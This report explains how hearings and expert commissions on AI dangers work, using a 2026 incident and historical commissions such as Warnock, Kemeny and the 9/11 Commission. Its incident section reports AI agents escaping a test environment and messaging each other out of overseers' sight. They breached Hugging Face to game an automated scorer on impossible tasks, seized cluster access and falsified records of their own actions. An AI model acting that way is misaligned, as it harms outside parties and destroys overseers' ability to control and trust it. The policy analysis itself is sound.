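# Hearings and expert commissions on the dangers of AI: how they are set up and what they have produced

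## What hearings and expert commissions are, and why AI has prompted calls for them

Few legislators know a new technology well enough to judge its dangers unaided, so legislatures and governments have long sought outside help, mainly through hearings and expert commissions. A hearing is a formal session in which a legislative committee takes evidence from witnesses, usually in public and on the record. An expert commission is a temporary body that a legislature or government appoints to investigate a question and report on it. Most of its members are not sitting legislators. Private briefings, special committees, task forces of legislators and international panels of scientists serve related purposes.

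All of these have taken up artificial intelligence at some point, and in the summer of 2026 the calls for more of them grew much louder. The immediate cause was a break-in. AI agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing got out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, running commands and using software, without a person approving each step.)

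### The forms and their powers

Except for its last row, the table follows the practice of the US Congress, where most of the 2026 calls arose. A subpoena legally requires someone to appear or hand over documents, while an invitation does not.

| Form | Who appoints or convenes | Who sits | Legal powers | Typical product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | A committee, led by its chair | The committee's legislators, who question witnesses | Subpoena, though most witnesses come by invitation | Testimony and a public record |
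| Closed briefing | Any legislator or committee | Legislators and invited experts | None | Usually nothing public |
| Select committee | A chamber, by vote; leaders name members | Legislators, from both chambers if it is a joint one | Those the chamber grants, often including subpoena | Hearings and a report |
| Legislators' task force | Party leaders or committee chairs | Legislators | Usually none of its own | A report with recommendations |
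| Statutory commission | The officials whom the law names, often congressional leaders | Mostly outside experts and former officials | Those the law grants | A report with recommendations |
| Scientific panel | Governments, often jointly | Researchers | None | An assessment of evidence, without recommendations |

A public hearing puts claims on the record under the speaker's own name and lets legislators press witnesses directly. It cannot change a law or settle a technical dispute, and its usefulness depends a good deal on who attends. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), the official page for a subcommittee hearing on September 30, lists the witnesses and links to their written testimony. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is not on the list. The subcommittee's chairman, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, said Altman had declined an invitation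 (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The printed record of a hearing can come late. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025) records a November 2024 hearing but has a printing date a year later.

Experts can talk more freely at a closed briefing, and legislators can admit what they do not know, but the public learns little and nobody has to attend. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* described a closed briefing that Sanders, the Vermont independent, planned for September 16, 2026. Senators of both parties were to spend an hour hearing from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach.

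A select committee can keep the same legislators and staff on one subject for months, unlike a single hearing. In Congress, though, it often cannot send bills to the floor. In Britain the term also covers the permanent committees that scrutinize government departments. A task force is quicker to set up because party leaders can name its members, and it can work out a position that both parties share. But without subpoena power, it hears only from people who are willing to talk.

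*Congressional Commissions* (2017), from the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan staff who do research for Congress, lists five features of a congressional commission: Congress establishes it, it is temporary, it advises, Members of Congress appoint some or all of its members, and it reports to Congress. Some commissions only commemorate something. Policy commissions study a problem or investigate an event, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then typically recommend legislative or executive action, the Congressional Research Service notes. An advisory commission cannot enact its own recommendations. *Designing Congressional Commissions*, also from the Congressional Research Service, explains that Congress writes a new statute for each commission, commonly with deadlines for appointing the commissioners and delivering the work. Structures and powers often differ a great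 deal between commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), so one has to read the statute to learn whether a particular commission can make a company hand over its records.

A scientific panel is designed to be further removed from political decisions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations General Assembly created in 2025, describes its job as documenting where scientists agree and disagree while remaining "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The Assembly appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and no UN office reviews or approves their findings, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Their annual reports and shorter briefs on new issues cover only non-military AI. The panel can give governments a common set of facts, but it cannot demand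 evidence from companies.

### Misuse, loss of control and automated AI research

People who warn about AI in these settings mean different things by danger, and three of them matter most here.

The simplest danger is misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm. In December 2025, four witnesses testified to two House Homeland Security subcommittees about a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party that had used Anthropic's AI model Claude for largely autonomous espionage against about 30 targets. Lee describes that session in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*. Concern about misuse extends to biology. Senator Maria Cantwell told a hearing in the week after OpenAI's disclosure that AI can design viruses, toxins and biological weapons, including new pathogens that are hard to detect, according to remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

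Loss of control can occur without a malicious user. The UN panel uses the term for a situation in which people cannot reliably steer, restrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, named three conditions that could together cause it: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. Bengio judged that all three were present in the OpenAI case. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

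Automated AI R&D means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a small research nonprofit, told senators on September 30 that AI already writes almost all the code at the leading companies, and that they have begun training it to do the rest of the research process (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He put the chance that they succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organization Apollo Research, told the same hearing that the leading laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. These are personal forecasts, though from people who follow the work closely.

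The danger is that automating AI research could weaken human supervision. Kokotajlo compared people today to managers of AI employees. He said that after automation they would be more like the board of directors of a company made up entirely of AIs, relying on AI-written explanations of what was happening as events sped up. Automated research could therefore make a loss of control both more likely and harder to notice.

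The three differ in where investigators can find evidence. Misuse usually has victims outside the AI company who can testify. Evidence about loss of control and automated research is mostly inside a few companies, in test logs and in their staff's daily work. A committee or panel that cannot compel disclosure must rely on what those companies publish and what current or former employees are willing to tell it. The law is also less settled. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that criminal statutes have traditionally depended on proof of human intent, which is a poor fit for a system acting on its own.

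### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models ran under reduced safeguards and that one internal research model was responsible for most of what followed. OpenAI had intended the agents to work offline and separately, but many found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and by July 11 they were inside Hugging Face's systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* states that no human directed the individual steps.

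Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16, before anyone had publicly tied it to OpenAI. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, by which time agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Staff connected the activity to the Hugging Face breach the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21. The agents had obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. It also acknowledged that an internal team had seen some of the early behavior in late May, and that the leaders handling a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant it was.

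The usual figures for the scale of the incident come from Chris Painter, president of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Painter testified on September 30 that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the same numbers for the board and the breach, but puts the number of agents launched at "tens of thousands".

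The agents did this mostly to cheat on a test. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for another way to get a passing score. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board were from that group. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained their answers. The scorer did not check this. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, which is a problem for any future inquiry that would rely on such records.

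OpenAI investigated the incident itself and consulted outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted an independent investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, who was working under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. Semafor reported that many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

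This was unusually deep access for outsiders, but it had limits. The review concentrated on the week from July 7 to July 13. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's handling of the affair. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, though METR stated that nothing important to the conclusions had been removed except where the text notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in the future, and that this concern had influenced some of its drafting decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* pointed out that METR had never presented the exercise as a full inquiry into root causes.

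Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length an article by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI. After a plane crash, government investigators have legal authority to compel evidence. Arnold and Llerena argued that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do the same for an AI incident. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined this incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

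There is less agreement on what kind of failure it was. The UN panel devoted its first brief to the case and treated it as evidence of one possible route to loss of control. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that this treats a company's poor oversight as a technical mystery and neglects ordinary corporate liability. They have a point about the panel's emphasis, but the panel did name neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default explanation and the immediate lesson. It was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Both explanations could be true. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot".

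### From the breach to the calls for hearings

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, lawmakers had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" to let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), and six House members from both parties wanted independent security audits of the most powerful models. Demands for an inquiry followed. The advocacy group Public Citizen called for a congressional investigation, a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Lori Trahan each called for hearings, and 20 representatives signed a letter asking the Speaker of the House to schedule open hearings.

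For weeks little came of it. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) found no committee preparing a hearing as of September 4, when the Senate was in recess and the House was about to leave for the midterm campaign. Hawley then opened an investigation, which the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* linked to a wider backlash against the most advanced AI models. The resignation of the researcher Jacob Coxon added to the pressure. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Hawley sent Altman 16 questions and asked for answers by October 1. The public hearing took place on September 30.

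By autumn some in Congress wanted a new body. Like the earlier letters and hearings, this idea rested on the assumption that questioning witnesses or appointing experts changes what governments do about a dangerous technology. One can check that assumption against a long record, most of it older than AI, of what such bodies have produced and under what conditions.

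## Commissions on earlier dangerous technologies and what became of their advice

In October 1945, less than three months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US Senate created a special committee on atomic energy. The committee's bill became law in August 1946. Few later bodies have been as successful, and governments rejected the main proposals of some.

The table compares six cases. Recombinant DNA has two rows because a federal agency and a city council dealt with the same risk in different ways. The table includes the 9/11 Commission, which did not study a technology, because it is the precedent Americans cite most often when they want an inquiry. Andy Wright, writing for the law and security site Just Security, called the demand for a "9/11-style" commission "a standard refrain".

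| Body | Trigger | Appointed by | Members | Time to report | Main advice | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, 1945–46 | Atomic bombing of Japan | The Senate | 11 senators | About two months to a bill | Civilian control of atomic energy | Law in August 1946, with concessions to the military |
| Asilomar meeting and NIH guidelines, 1975–76 | Scientists' own worries about gene splicing | National Academy of Sciences, then the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | About 140 participants, mostly biologists; then an NIH advisory committee | 16 months from meeting to guidelines | Match containment to the estimated risk | Binding on NIH-funded work; no federal law |
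| Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, 1976–77 | Harvard's plan for a gene-splicing laboratory | The city manager, for the city council | Local residents from outside the field | About five months | Allow the work, with extra safeguards | City ordinance in February 1977 |
| Kemeny Commission, 1979 | Reactor accident at Three Mile Island | President Carter | 12 | Six and a half months | Replace the nuclear regulator's five commissioners with one administrator; retrain operators | Much of it adopted, but the commissioners stayed |
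| Warnock Committee, 1982–84 | First birth from in vitro fertilization | British ministers | 16 | Two years | License embryo research and stop it at 14 days | Law in 1990 |
| Rogers Commission, 1986 | Loss of the space shuttle Challenger | President Reagan | 13 | Four months | Redesign the booster joint; strengthen safety oversight | NASA adopted nearly all of it |
| 9/11 Commission, 2002–04 | Terrorist attacks of 2001 | Party leaders and the president, under a law | 10 | 20 months | A director of national intelligence and a counterterrorism center | Law in December 2004, with a weaker director |

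### Atomic energy and gene splicing

The Senate committee began as a reaction against the May-Johnson bill, drafted by the War Department, which would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission on which serving officers could sit. A House committee held one day of hearings on the bill and added a second only after physicists from the wartime bomb project protested. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how those scientists became political activists over military control. Senator Arthur Vandenberg tried and failed to get a joint committee. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, then persuaded the Senate to set up its own committee and became its chairman. Its members included Edwin Johnson, the May-Johnson bill's Senate sponsor, according to a list kept by the physics organization AIP.

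McMahon held daily hearings until December 20, when he introduced a substitute bill. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb program, objected to the weak security provisions, the small role for the military and the full-time commissioners, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the program. President Truman sided with McMahon and, in a letter of February 2, 1946, urged the committee to get a law enacted "with utmost speed" (Truman, 1946). The senators still made concessions. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke that month, and the final act included a military liaison committee and severe penalties for revealing atomic secrets. The committee was the only body in the table whose members could turn their conclusions into a bill and vote for it.

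The warning about recombinant DNA came from scientists in the field. The technique joins genetic material from different organisms, and some researchers feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences group under the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to start again. They agreed that most work could resume under physical and biological containment, with stricter measures for experiments judged riskier, and that a few experiments should wait. The organizers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda, which made agreement easier.

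An NIH advisory committee met the day after the Asilomar conference ended and spent the next 16 months turning the conference's conclusions into rules. NIH enforced the rules through its grants, so they did not bind private companies. Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to companies but passed none. As research continued without an accident, NIH relaxed the rules.

When Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for moderately hazardous gene-splicing work and some of its own biologists objected, the city council was unwilling to leave the decision to scientists alone. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing for June 23, 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. After a second hearing in July, the council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, later extended it, and had the city manager appoint a review board of residents, none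 of whom worked in the field. They questioned scientists on both sides for months and in January 1977 unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules, with added safeguards such as a city biohazards committee. Their conclusion was nearly the same as NIH's, although opponents of the hearings had warned that amateurs would shut down science in Cambridge. The council made the recommendations an ordinance the next month, which gave them the force of law for everyone in the city, unlike the NIH rules.

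### Inquiries after disasters

President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission two weeks after the March 28, 1979, accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Its chairman, John Kemeny, was a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Only one of the 12 members was a nuclear engineer. The others included a sociologist, the governor of Arizona, a union president and a woman who lived near the plant. Congress passed a resolution giving the commission subpoena power, which a president cannot grant alone.

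The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, concluded that equipment faults started the accident but operators' mistakes made it serious. It traced those mistakes to poor training, confusing control rooms and an industry-wide belief that plants were already safe enough. The commissioners disagreed over whether to stop licensing new reactors, and no version of a moratorium won the seven votes it needed. The boldest proposal they agreed on was to replace the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with a single administrator. President Carter kept the NRC but replaced its chairman and gave the post more authority. The utilities acted faster, founding an institute before the end of 1979 to inspect one another's plants and set training standards.

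President Reagan gave the Rogers Commission 120 days to explain why the space shuttle Challenger had broken up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing seven people. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, chaired it, and its members included the astronauts Neil Armstrong and Sally Ride and the physicist Richard Feynman. The commission found that a rubber seal in a booster rocket had failed in the cold, and that the managers who approved the launch had not known how strongly the booster's engineers opposed it. In an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman wrote that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

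NASA redesigned the joint, created a new safety office and flew again in September 1988. The commission was a clear success by the usual measure, and the hardware fix was permanent, but NASA's habits of judgment improved only for a time. After the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003, the board that investigated found many of the same organizational faults.

Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002, more than a year after the attacks, once the White House had dropped its opposition. The commission had five Republicans, five Democrats and, according to the Congressional Research Service, 80 full-time paid employees. All ten members signed the July 2004 report. The political scientist Jordan Tama (2011), in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, attributed their unanimity partly to the long hours they spent together in private. Slade Gorton, a Republican member, recalled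 that members' ties to each other came to matter more than their ties outside the group, and that he and others chose not to write minority opinions that would have weakened the report.

President Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees at first opposed the central proposal, a director with authority over all the intelligence agencies. The commissioners worked hard to build public support, which persuaded these opponents to accept the idea. Congress passed the law in December but withheld much of the control over budgets and staff that the commissioners had wanted the director to have. Philip Zelikow, who directed the commission's staff, cautioned in *The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004* (2012) that large organizational change in the United States comes by "evolutions, not revolutions". The idea of such a director, for example, was more than 30 years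 old.

### How the Warnock Committee arrived at fourteen days

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), was born in England in 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilize an egg outside the body, which also gave laboratories human embryos to study, and no country had a law on what they could do with them. British ministers set up an inquiry in July 1982 under the Oxford philosopher Mary Warnock. According to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, its task was to recommend policies and safeguards in light of the social, ethical and legal implications.

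The Warnock committee met 18 times in less than 21 months. In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, the sociologist Sarah Franklin reconstructed its private discussions from government files she found in a Lancashire repository in 2016. All 16 members supported IVF but were split over embryo research.

The inquiry's members narrowed the problem early on by agreeing to ask how much protection an embryo should have, rather than when life begins, which they considered a matter of belief as much as science. The civil servants who staffed the inquiry then listed practical questions, including whether research should stop at five to six days after fertilization, when the embryo begins to implant in the womb; at 11 to 12 days, when implantation ends; or at 14 days. The staff also warned against tying the limit to how long a laboratory could keep an embryo alive, because a technical advance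 could overturn it.

The committee spent all of November 9, 1983, on the subject. The first paper on the agenda was a count of letters received: eight in favor of IVF, 123 against IVF or surrogacy, and 284 against experiments on embryos. Warnock had told the staff privately that she had no objection to such experiments at any stage, but she recognized that public feeling required controls and probably a cut-off.

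Anne McLaren, the committee's senior biologist, supplied the reasoning for the 14-day limit. Most cells of a very early embryo form the placenta and membranes, and only a small cluster, which flattens into a disc, becomes the fetus. At about two weeks a groove called the primitive streak appears on the disc. Until then nobody can tell whether the disc will become one individual, twins or none. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, recalled in 2008 that this argument persuaded most members that 14 days was as good a cut-off as any.

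By the end of the November meeting the members had a line of reasoning but had not agreed on a number of days. A Home Office inspector had suggested 20. On December 8 some members proposed 14, saying that scientists widely regarded it as reasonable, and the committee agreed. The minutes linked the number to the end of implantation and to the primitive streak.

Warnock later explained why the members specified a number of days rather than relying on the primitive streak alone. Another scientist might have named a different stage as the important one, or claimed that a particular embryo was developing late, but with a number "you could count the days on the calendar". Going past the limit was going to be a crime, so the limit had to be clear. Croft was more candid about the rule's weakness, calling the justification "tortuous" because no single moment makes an embryo special.

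Seven of the 16 members dissented on research. Three rejected it altogether, as Cavaliere (2017) notes in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, and the other four objected to creating embryos specially for research. So 13 members accepted some research up to 14 days, but only nine accepted creating embryos for it. The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) gave the majority's recommendations in the main text and printed three signed statements of dissent at the end, two on research and one on surrogacy. Members of Parliament could see who disagreed and on which point, and the majority did not have to make its advice vague to get everyone to sign.

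Ministers published the Warnock report on July 18, 1984. In January 1985 the health minister, Kenneth Clarke, told the Commons that the government was still considering the public and parliamentary response (Hansard, *Warnock Report*, 1985). Parliament acted faster on surrogacy, banning commercial agencies by July 1985, after newspapers reported in January that a British woman had borne a child for a foreign couple under a paid contract.

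Embryo research had no such event to force a decision, and its opponents were ahead. In February 1985 the Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell that would have stopped the research. The bill failed only because its supporters ran out of parliamentary time. Research funders and the obstetricians' professional college then set up a voluntary licensing body that applied Warnock's rules without legal force. Warnock and McLaren lobbied for years. Supporters of research began to call the embryo before 14 days a "pre-embryo", a term that critics considered a political invention.

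The Commons finally voted in April 1990, backing embryo research by 364 to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act created a licensing authority and made it a criminal offense to keep an embryo in the laboratory after the primitive streak appears, or after 14 days at the latest. According to Franklin, all 64 of the committee's recommendations became law more or less unchanged.

*Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* traces the 14-day limit on embryo research to a 1979 report for the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare. That report did not lead to an American statute. The British committee later relied on much the same biology, but it also proposed a regulator and penalties, and its chair kept campaigning after its report came out. More than a dozen countries now use the limit.

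Philosophers on both sides attacked the 14-day rule as arbitrary, since nothing morally decisive separates day 13 from day 15. Cavaliere replied that the committee's purpose was to find a rule that people with incompatible beliefs could accept. For decades the rule also hardly restricted researchers, because they could not keep embryos alive for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days, and calls to extend the limit followed immediately. Agreement must have been easier because the rule did not yet hinder research when the committee settled on it.

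### The Office of Technology Assessment

Each of these bodies disbanded or turned to other work when it had finished. Congress tried a permanent alternative, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972, when members felt outmatched by the executive branch's experts on subjects such as supersonic aircraft and missile defense. OTA worked only for Congress, and its board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties.

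A committee chair asked for a study, often with the support of the other party's senior member, and the board decided whether to approve it. OTA staff then recruited an advisory panel of outside experts and affected groups, commissioned papers, sent drafts for review and published a report, usually after a year or two. The reports set out policy options and the likely consequences of each but did not recommend one. The climate panel IPCC later adopted the same practice. By 1995 OTA had produced about 750 studies, on subjects from nuclear proliferation to genetic testing.

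The method used by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) protected it from some disputes, but not all. In 1984 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, wrote an OTA paper concluding that a near-perfect shield against Soviet missiles was too remote a prospect to serve as the basis for policy. This contradicted President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. The Defense Department demanded a retraction, and OTA asked outside reviewers to examine the paper. They upheld it, but some Republicans continued to regard the office as hostile.

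Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to cut government, and wanted to start with Congress itself. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a budget of about $22 million and about 140 full-time staff. Critics said its studies often arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform, and that other agencies and the National Academies could do the same work. Defenders answered that it saved far more than it cost. The House at one point voted to keep a smaller version, but the final budget contained only enough money to close OTA, and it shut down in September 1995.

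Congress never repealed the law that established OTA, so it could restore the office by funding it. Several attempts to do so have failed, though the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, enlarged its own technology assessment team in 2019. Without OTA, legislators facing a new technology have depended more on witnesses and new commissions. OTA was politically vulnerable because, unlike a temporary commission that disbands after reporting, it needed funding every year from the legislators its reports had annoyed.

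### When commissions change policy

Political scientists have studied whether the well-known successes are typical. In an early study, Thomas Wolanin followed 99 commissions and found that the executive branch or Congress had acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of them. Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, the most thorough later work, examines all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. It includes only temporary advisory panels with at least one private citizen as a member, so a committee like McMahon's would not qualify.

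Tama measured influence by checking whether the government adopted a commission's main proposals, in whole or in part, within two years. He also scored commissions from one to five, based on interviews with 209 commissioners, staff members and officials. The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

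Commissions tended to have more influence when they followed a crisis, which Tama defined as a disaster or government scandal, when the executive branch rather than Congress appointed them, and when their mandate was narrow. The crisis mattered most. Presidents can appoint members faster than Congress and tend to choose less polarized groups, so the commission can report while the pressure for change lasts. A narrow mandate makes unanimity easier, and more than two-thirds of the panels achieved it. McDowall's *Learning from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission* reports that the most successful type, created by the executive branch after a crisis, has about half its recommendations carried out, while commissions without a crisis have around 31 percent fully adopted. Technical expertise mattered less than one might expect. Tama argued that most commissions persuade because respected people from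 both parties have agreed, often on a proposal that already existed.

Tama points out the irony that politicians who appoint a commission to relieve pressure tend to get more reform than those who appoint one to promote reform. In 2004 President Bush created the Robb-Silberman Commission largely to contain the scandal over Iraq's missing weapons of mass destruction. It made 74 proposals, and the White House pushed many of them through over the objections of the FBI and parts of the Justice Department. Officials from both told Tama that the reorganizations would not have happened without the report. Their accounts are stronger evidence of the commission's influence than the correlation between crises and reform, since a crisis creates pressure for change with or without a commission.

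Tama's reviewers were impressed but doubted his measurements. In *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012) pointed out that the top-scoring 9/11 Commission met only one of Tama's three conditions, since Congress had created it and given it a broad mandate. Loch Johnson, another reviewer, noted that the median score rested on six interviews and some scores on as few as two. By Tama's own account, the government had adopted none of the main proposals of a 2000 commission on terrorism, yet that commission outscored the 1996 Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence. The anomaly is real, though Johnson was not a neutral judge because he had worked for Aspin-Brown.

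Amy Zegart, another political scientist, reached a much gloomier conclusion about commissions on intelligence agencies. She reviewed 12 major commissions and task forces that reported between 1991 and the September 11 attacks. Most had called for similar organizational changes, and the agencies had carried out very little. Tama replied that Zegart counted recommendations only if they were implemented, while he counted them once they were adopted, and that the panels of the 1990s had not been prompted by a crisis. Both points are fair, and they make the two sets of results compatible. A commission's record also depends heavily on when it is judged. Judged two years after its report, the Rogers Commission had succeeded, but its success is less clear after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

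In a 2004 article, *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes*, Zegart also disputed the common view that presidents appoint commissions mainly to avoid blame. She distinguished three purposes: winning public support for something the president already wants, giving officials new facts and ideas, and brokering agreement among quarreling interests. The Kemeny and Rogers commissions were mostly for fact-finding. Warnock's committee, though British, was closer to a broker. A body suited to one purpose may be poor at another, because an accident investigation needs engineers and subpoenas, while a moral compromise needs members whom the opposing camps will trust.

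### Did these bodies postpone decisions?

Critics have long accused commissions of delaying decisions. The Congressional Research Service, which counts more than 170 congressional commissions since 1989, lists "blame avoidance" among the standard criticisms, meaning that legislators get credit for addressing a subject without taking a position on it. But showing that a commission delayed a decision requires showing that the government could otherwise have decided sooner.

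The accident inquiries do well by that test. Rogers reported in four months and Kemeny in less than seven, and neither the space agency nor the nuclear regulator could sensibly have rewritten its rules before someone had worked out what went wrong. The 9/11 case is mixed. Intelligence reform came more than three years after the attacks, but most of the delay came before the commission existed or while it was working, and Congress passed the law within five months of the report.

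McMahon's committee deliberately postponed a decision. Without its hearings, Congress might have passed the May-Johnson bill in the fall of 1945. The Cambridge council also delayed openly, but it stopped the disputed experiments while it waited. Delay favors caution if the government halts the risky activity during the inquiry, but otherwise it benefits whoever is already doing it.

The British case fits the accusation best, at least in how long it took. Twelve years passed between Louise Brown's birth and the act, six of them after the committee had finished. For most of that time scientists worked under voluntary rules. Yet the vote on Powell's bill suggests that a quick decision in 1985 would have banned the research. Supporters of research used the delay to change minds. Opponents could reasonably say that the inquiry and the long consultation after it had deprived them of a victory.

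These cases are famous partly because governments acted on them, so they make commissions as a whole look more effective than they are. The Kerner Commission's 1968 report on urban riots sold more than two million copies, but Tama found that it led to no significant change in policy. The Hart-Rudman Commission warned in January 2001 of a direct attack on American soil, and the new administration largely ignored it. After September 11, Senator Joseph Lieberman took up its main proposal, which became the Department of Homeland Security. In 2010 only 11 of the 18 members of President Obama's deficit commission backed its plan, and Congress did not adopt it. Twelve of the 18 were sitting legislators, under the same party pressures as their colleagues.

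Miller and Reeves (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions*, ran four survey experiments and found that the public approved no more of a president who created a commission than of one who acted directly. Presidents who appoint commissions to look good may therefore be wasting their effort. A leader might still want a commission to keep a subject out of the news, but the experiments did not measure that effect.

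The earlier commissions also suggest that a precedent for AI should be chosen with care. Zoë Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, cited the 9/11 Commission in calling for a body that would make its first report within six months. The Kemeny and Rogers commissions worked at that pace, but presidents appointed each of them within two weeks of an accident to explain a single event. Baird's commission would have to define the government's role, developers' duties, information sharing and the alliances to seek abroad, and Congress had yet to agree on its members. Congress took 14 months to create the 9/11 Commission, which then needed 20 months for a comparably broad task.

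## How a legislative hearing works and who controls it

A hearing needs no new law, so Congress can arrange one much faster than a commission. In the House of Representatives, the committee chair, who belongs to the majority party, picks the subject and normally gives at least a week's notice. The committee's senior minority member, called the ranking member, has some rights over the proceedings but cannot call a hearing.

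### From the announcement to the printed record

Staff look for witnesses and members suggest names, but the chair decides who testifies. The minority party usually gets some of the witnesses. House Rules Committee Democrats (2011) told colleagues that some committees gave the minority a third of the witnesses, while others gave it one per panel. A majority of the minority members can also demand a day of hearings with their own witnesses, a right that the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* traces to a 1970 law. The chair still sets the date. If a minority witness declines to come, the committee may issue a subpoena but does not have to (Congressional Research Service, 2007).

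Witnesses file written testimony in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), those from outside government must also submit a résumé and list any federal grants, federal contracts and foreign government payments from the past 36 months that relate to the hearing's subject. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organization with a stake in the subject. The rule does not require them to disclose company shares or research funding from companies, which are the more likely conflicts of interest for an AI expert.

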